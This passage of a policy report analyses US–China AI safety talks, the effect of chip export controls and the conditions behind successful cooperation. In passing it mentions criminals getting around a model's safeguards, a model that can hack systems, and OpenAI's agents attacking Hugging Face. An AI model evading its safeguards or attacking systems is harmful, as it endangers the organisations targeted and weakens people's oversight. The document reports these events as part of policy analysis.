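Some former officials think discussing AI safety would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A meeting could be useful to the United States even if it produced no joint progress, though Chinese officials would have a reason to reveal less. Semafor found that American opinion did not divide neatly by party. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details, while sceptics thought it could backfire.

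### Where the findings meet

The three studies asked different questions and did not cover the same topics, so the comparison has gaps. They are also not fully independent, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers and Kimmel took some of the poll's topics from the paper on policy documents.

| Topic | Risk of joint work (Bucknall and colleagues) | Overlap in documents (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Poll (Kimmel) |
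|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Low, with some danger to secrets | Moderate for outside audits, the closest category | Not among the four leaders |
| Evaluation | Higher, especially for weapons and hacking | Moderate: both want tests, but of different things | Not among the four leaders |
| Incident reporting | Minimal for a shared standard | Not rated separately | Not among the four leaders |
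| Nuclear command | Not rated | Not rated | Nuclear risk in general: a leader, and feasible to officials |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Not rated separately | Shared concern about theft of models | A leader, but officials doubted its feasibility |
| Loss of control | Lower for testing monitoring systems than for testing models | Limited in Chinese documents up to April 2024 | Not among the four leaders |

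Misuse by non-state actors is the topic with the broadest support. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend it for government talks because neither country wants a criminal group to steal a powerful model, and the expert poll ranked it among the top topics. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess it, but their criteria suggest how to discuss it safely. The two governments could agree on which kinds of help a model must refuse and compare procedures for protecting model weights, while keeping their tests for biological weapons private.

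Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends something similar, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks improving each country's ability to build safe AI matters more than getting both to adopt the same measures. The two countries would share selected information about new threats and how to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. For example, an American company that found criminals using a new trick to get around its safeguards could warn a Chinese developer. Even this carries some risk, because the trick remains usable until both companies have blocked it.

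The sources conflict most over biological and chemical weapons. The poll's participants ranked them near the top, but Bucknall and colleagues single out tests in this area as likely to expose sensitive knowledge. Kimmel proposes starting with low-effort exchanges of information and moving towards closer technical cooperation. By Bucknall's criteria, the risk would rise at each step, and talks might have to stop before reaching the tests that would show whether the safeguards worked.

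Verification is among the safest areas for joint research, and without it neither government could check the other's promises. But Kimmel thinks China is reluctant to accept the openness that arms control requires, and may see proposals to declare computing power as a covert attempt to contain the country. Researchers could still develop verification tools together before either government agreed to their use.

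A topic can be politically acceptable but technically risky, as joint repair of open-source software shows. The former officials considered it feasible, presumably because both countries depend on much of the same code. But attackers can exploit a flaw until it is repaired, so if the two governments shared a list of unrepaired flaws, each would have to trust the other not to use it. Jointly publishing repairs would be safer than exchanging unrepaired flaws in private.

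Within weeks of the poll, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This fits RAND's advice, and Bucknall and colleagues rated incident standards as low risk, although incident reporting was not among the top topics in the poll. The agreement does not prove that the former officials were too pessimistic, because Kimmel had asked them about meaningful progress and the governments have not yet shown that either side would respond when the other used the channel.

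## How export controls affected engagement, and what successful efforts shared

Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. Eight months earlier, Washington had made the H200 chip easier to sell to China. Three months before the agreement, it had used its export control powers to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Whether the agreement followed a loosening or a tightening therefore depends on how far back one looks, and the same is true of many of the other cases.

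### Controls and talks side by side

The table covers the six months after each change. If two periods overlap, an event that falls in both is listed only under the later change. The table uses the yardstick's four steps: a repeat meeting, an agreed text, a change in an institution, and an outside check.

| Change in the controls | Engagement in the next six months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, tightened: first AI chip rule | No official AI talks | None |
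| October 2023, tightened: rule extended to modified Nvidia chips | Bletchley Declaration; Xi agrees to AI talks at Woodside; scientists agree on red lines in Beijing | Second step at Bletchley and for the scientists; first step for Woodside, once the talks took place |
| December 2024 to April 2025, tightened: memory controls, Zhipu and Beijing Academy listings, H20 licences | No US–China official AI talks; China signs the Paris declaration; first Singapore Consensus | None between Washington and Beijing; second step elsewhere |
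| May to August 2025, loosened: AI Diffusion Rule dropped, H20 sales allowed | No US–China official AI talks; first British–Chinese dialogue; scientists' statement in Shanghai | None between Washington and Beijing; second step for the scientists |
| September 2025, tightened, then suspended within weeks: affiliates rule | China raises AI when Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | None |
| December 2025 and January 2026, loosened: H200 sales | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue; second Singapore Consensus | First step, once the dialogue began in September; second step for the scientists |
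| June 2026, tightened: order on access to Anthropic's models | New York talks; Washington agreement; Z.ai's staged release | Second step for the governments; third for Z.ai |
| November 2026, tightened: remote use of chips | Shenzhen summit | First step so far |

The affiliates rule was too short-lived to count, and the November rule is too recent. Of the other six changes, four tightened controls and two loosened them. Progress between Washington and Beijing followed two of the four tightenings and one of the two loosenings, so the proportions are the same. But one of those tightenings, the June order, concerned models rather than chips. Without it, progress followed one of three tightenings and one of two loosenings, and reclassifying a single case would reverse which proportion is higher.

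The six-month limit also excludes two events from the table. The Geneva talks took place seven months after the October 2023 rule, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons came thirteen months after that rule and sixteen days before the next one.

The year 2025 is more informative than the count. Washington tightened the chip export rules, loosened them, tightened them again and then suspended the new restriction. It held no official AI talks with China at any point that year. In South Korea that October, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and nothing had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS (2026). The lack of talks is much more consistent with an administration that didn't want to discuss AI safety than with the effect of any chip rule.

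### Do the controls poison the talks?

On 17 November 2026, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Beijing also promised countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Some Chinese scholars say such measures also damage the AI talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, for example, said each new batch of sanctions made her dialogue with Brookings harder.

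Geneva is the best evidence for this view, because the Chinese delegation used some of its limited time to protest American restrictions and the two sides never held a second round. But although Beijing breaks off talks when it is angry enough, as it did with the military talks in 2022, there is no public case of it cancelling an AI meeting over a chip rule. In July 2026, the month after the order on Anthropic's models, officials were planning the September session, even though the Washington Examiner connected the order with a hacking incident linked to China.

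China's interest in American chips has also varied. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) points out that Beijing was itself restricting imports of American chips because it wanted its companies to rely on domestic ones. By September, looser controls were reportedly among Xi's main requests again.

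In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a dispute inside China between security hawks, who distrust American chips, and officials who want the computing power for economic development. This division could explain why the government demands looser controls but delays the purchases it is allowed to make.

The record therefore supports a mild form of the complaint. Chip controls have taken up time and reduced goodwill in official talks, and may have made some Chinese participants less frank, but they have not visibly stopped the talks.

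### Do the controls bring Beijing to the table?

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by Chris McGuire, makes the fullest case for controls as leverage. McGuire led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. In his view, Beijing therefore treats safety talks as a way to obtain chips and won't accept limits that would stop it catching up.

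McGuire thinks Beijing would change its mind if the American lead grew quickly and Chinese leaders saw American models as a serious threat. China would then gain from an agreement that put even modest limits on the United States. It would keep its promises because it would expect Washington, with its better models, to catch any cheating and retaliate.

He estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He would combine this "maximum pressure" with a dialogue that covers safety and excludes chips.

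Washington has not tried this policy. It has left gaps in the controls and deliberately made a large one for the H200, so the record since 2022 can neither confirm nor refute McGuire's prediction. The record does raise doubts about his premise that Beijing has long sought an AI safety dialogue. Gewirtz, who worked at the same council, recalls Beijing rebuffing the Americans. Both may be right if Beijing wanted talks that included chips and resisted talks about safety alone.

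The plan also has a weakness on the American side, because it requires Washington to accept some limits on its own models when it is furthest ahead and least needs a deal. Fear of biological weapons might keep Washington interested, but the Trump administration had a lead in 2025 and showed no interest in safety talks.

Bessent argues more simply that the United States can risk talking because it is ahead. The best support for this is China's reaction to Mythos, Anthropic's model that can hack computer systems. Lee writes in DigiChina that Chinese officials first dismissed the model's abilities as hype or as a pretext for restricting access. Later they worried that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks exposed.

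This fear is close to the one McGuire hopes to create, but it was caused by a new model rather than a new chip rule, and it arose while Washington was loosening restrictions on chip sales. Earlier controls may have helped preserve the lead that made Mythos frightening, though nobody has measured their effect.

A writer in Townhall (2026) also gave a first-hand account of meeting Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. They complained about export controls, then limits on remote computing, then the Entity List, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. The writer took this as proof that Trump's approach was working, but it could equally be evidence for the obstruction argument, since the complaints came before the safety discussion.

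Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026), which notes that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. People on each side can thus claim that the other entered talks out of weakness, and the published record contradicts neither claim.

The leverage may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that high demand makes the controls hard to enforce, with chip smuggling reportedly widespread. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing in DigiChina, argues that escalating in order to de-escalate is a dead end because each control invites retaliation. McGuire could answer that smuggling is a reason to enforce the rules better, but Triolo's objection is harder to answer because China can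 restrict its own exports.

### Do the experts work independently of the controls?

In a China Focus essay, Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation survives bad relations because private foundations can fund it and universities can host it without a diplomatic agreement. Li contrasts this with climate cooperation, which relied on leaders and their envoys and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

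Li gives other reasons too. A badly designed AI system can harm users in both countries, and researchers fill a gap because AI risk has no established international body like those for climate and health. Many of these researchers know each other. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, and Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, both had ties to the same Oxford research centre. If one series of meetings ended, those relationships could support another.

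The dates are consistent with the independence argument. The unofficial meetings and joint texts continued whether controls were tightened or loosened, and on 10 March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced models. However, Li explains how cooperation survived Trump's hostility to AI governance, and says little about chips. A privately funded dialogue can continue despite White House disapproval, but it must still comply with licence requirements. The argument is therefore strong for conversations and published papers, and weaker for confidential work with an organisation on the Entity List.

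Official talks depended less on the political climate in Washington than Li expected. In writing about the trade truce of October 2025, Li thought the two countries might not agree on a bilateral AI framework during Trump's presidency, but the two presidents agreed on one in 2026.

### Chips for safety

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject a deal that gives China chips in exchange for safer Chinese models, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI contest unrealistic and undesirable. He wants narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, with American developers advising on what to keep secret.

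The trade would be hard to keep balanced because a data centre can use an H200 for years after delivery, while the promised model testing could stop after one release. Washington could withhold later shipments as a penalty, but it would need to know that the tests had stopped, and no Western–Chinese effort has yet produced the outside checks this would require. McGuire thinks no agreement constraining China's AI development could be verified at present.

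Washington loosened the H200 rules without asking for anything on safety. Officials defended the sales as a way to increase American chipmakers' market share while keeping the lead in hardware (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Washington therefore missed the best chance to test whether it could trade chip access for concessions on safety. Beijing probably wouldn't have conceded much, given how slowly it let companies buy the chips.

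The two governments have since reached agreements without any public concession on chips, including in the September texts. In November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this had nothing to do with competition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the American lead had brought China to the talks. Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen supports only the general aim of keeping AI under human control, so the military agreement does not yet count as a shared text.

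These results weaken the case that Washington must offer China chips in exchange for progress on AI safety. But neither the incident channel nor the military promise slows China's development of AI. Beijing would give up far more by accepting foreign inspections or a limit on training, and it might then ask for something in return.

### What the Entity List did to Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

The Entity List applies to particular institutions, so its effects should be easier to see. On 16 January 2025 the United States listed ten companies of the Zhipu group, now Z.ai, on the grounds that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). In March the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support that modernisation,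 and for developing large models and chips for defence. Neither notice sets out the evidence for these claims.

By default, officials refuse licences to supply either organisation. The restrictions on the academy are broader than those on Zhipu because they also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The listings would also be hard to reverse as a goodwill gesture. According to the Federal Register, the interdepartmental committee in charge can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A single department could therefore stop the Commerce Department from delisting the academy to make a joint test easier.

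The two organisations described the consequences very differently. The academy, which called itself a private non-profit institution, said the decision undermined global AI collaboration (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025) and asked Washington to remove it from the list (Export Compliance Daily, *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List*, 2025). Zhipu objected to its listing but said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business (Zhang, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, 2025). Each had an interest in its own account, since the academy wanted to be taken off the list and Zhipu wanted to reassure its customers.

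MLex's news analysis *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* predicted trouble for Zhipu's foreign partnerships. Zhipu missed the safety framework deadline it had accepted in Seoul, but so did the other two Chinese signatories, neither of which appears in the January listing notice. Zhipu staged its release of GLM-5.3 nineteen months after the listing, so the listing evidently didn't prevent it from changing its safety practice.

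Staff at institutions on the US Entity List can still take part in public joint work. For example, someone from Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Western evaluators can still download models from Z.ai, which is also listed.

It is much harder to find out what stopped, because institutions seldom announce that they have cancelled a project, and some projects never start because a lawyer advises against them. The clearest sign of caution is the NeurIPS organisers' announcement in March 2026 that they would turn away papers from restricted institutions. Export rules exempt published research, so the ban appears to have gone further than the regulations required for institutions that are only on the Entity List. If a large conference with legal advice reacted this way, a small safety group might well avoid a listed partner altogether.

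There is less evidence about travel and funding. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept their funders and continued to meet in third countries through several rounds of restrictions. Their experience is weak evidence about newer groups, which may never have found a funder willing to take the legal risk.

### Comparing successes and failures

Seven conditions are often used to explain why some efforts succeed. In the next table, an effort counts as a success if it produced at least an agreed text. Efforts with weaker results include the Geneva talks, the British–Chinese dialogue and the December 2024 testing workshop in Singapore.

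| Condition | Succeeded with it | Achieved less with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Lima statement, scientists' red lines, incident channel | Singapore testing workshop | French–Chinese declaration, digital economy dialogue |
| A risk both sides fear | Lima, red lines, incident channel | Singapore testing workshop | French–Chinese declaration, which sets general aims |
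| Leaders' backing | Lima, incident channel | Geneva | Red lines, Singapore Consensus |
| Private funding | Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | No documented case | Lima, incident channel |
| A competent counterpart | Glossary, red lines, Singapore Consensus | Singapore testing workshop | Lima |
| Chips off the agenda | Red lines, Singapore Consensus | British–Chinese dialogue | Digital economy dialogue |
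| A recent shock | Incident channel, Z.ai's staged release | No clear case | Lima, red lines, glossary |

The last column lists at least one exception to every condition, so none was necessary for an agreed text. Most were not sufficient either. The conditions seem to matter more for what kind of result an effort achieves.

Narrow efforts have tended to come with specific promises, such as the Lima statement. McGuire doubts that Lima can be repeated, calling nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would give up. His judgement will look too pessimistic if Beijing confirms Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement, though the leaders would still have to define a "major" operation.

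The risks that worry both sides can change. According to Singer, only the Americans had come to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks. By 2026 Chinese institutions were testing for those risks themselves, so he thought the new talks had a better chance of success than the Geneva talks.

Leaders can start talks, but the Geneva talks achieved little even with both presidents' support. Accounts differ on what was missing. McGuire and Singer say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. The Asia Society says that the talks lacked technical expertise generally, and that the channel ended after the change of president mainly because generalists ran it. McGuire and Singer's account fits the make-up of the delegations better. Gewirtz also has a simpler explanation for the end of the channel, which is that the new administration didn't want one.

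The Asia Society is more persuasive about the present. CAISI tests models but cannot block their release, and in April 2026 the White House forced out its new director four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, but it does so in a Top Secret setting, which would make it an awkward partner for a Chinese laboratory. A technically competent institute can still be a poor counterpart if it has no authority or can't discuss its work.

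Private funding gives dialogues more time, so the Brookings and Tsinghua teams could spend years on definitions without showing a government any results. But the table can't show how often privately funded dialogues fail, because unsuccessful ones leave no public record.

McGuire and the Brookings commentators MacCarthy and Schonander agree that chips should stay off the agenda, though McGuire wants tighter controls alongside the talks. The digital economy dialogue did well without following that advice, but its participants could not use chip rules as a bargaining tool. The advice is more relevant to officials because they can.

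The argument about shocks has a Cold War precedent. McGuire writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but produced a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April was a much milder shock, but the United States and China agreed on their own communication channel about five months later, after OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. McGuire considers it irresponsible to wait for a disaster, and the Mythos case suggests that a demonstration of danger may be enough for a modest agreement.

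### Other explanations, and how few cases there are

The same events can both loosen chip rules and improve the talks. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that China's controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries depend on, frightened Washington into a technology détente. If he is right, pressure from Beijing helps explain both the H200 sales and the friendlier summits of 2026, and the chip sales may not have caused the AI dialogue. The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea makes the cause harder to identify, because both governments had reason to keep any dispute from endangering it.

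New controls can also have causes unrelated to AI talks. The November 2026 rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia that had increased scrutiny of chip exports, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that people expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's approach closely. The scandal, which had just led to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, may help explain the rule even if it was also a message to Xi before Shenzhen.

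AI models were also improving quickly. Officials in 2026 were discussing systems that could hack companies, which were much more capable than those discussed earlier in Geneva. The growing danger could have increased engagement each year regardless of the export controls.

There are too few cases to separate these causes. Seven conditions that can each be present or absent give 128 possible combinations, but the comparison covers only about ten efforts. Those efforts also aren't independent, since Yao, Xue and Bengio appear in several of them and the Lima and Washington agreements grew out of the same relationship. Deciding what counts as "narrow" or "competent" takes judgement, and anyone who already knows the results will be tempted to find those qualities in the successes.

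A better test of whether export controls obstruct engagement may come soon. Analysts interviewed by CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng. If the AI dialogue meets and the incident channel gets its contact points while the November rule stays in force, the obstruction argument will be harder to defend. If both stall, its supporters will blame the rule, but they will still have to show that tariffs weren't the cause.
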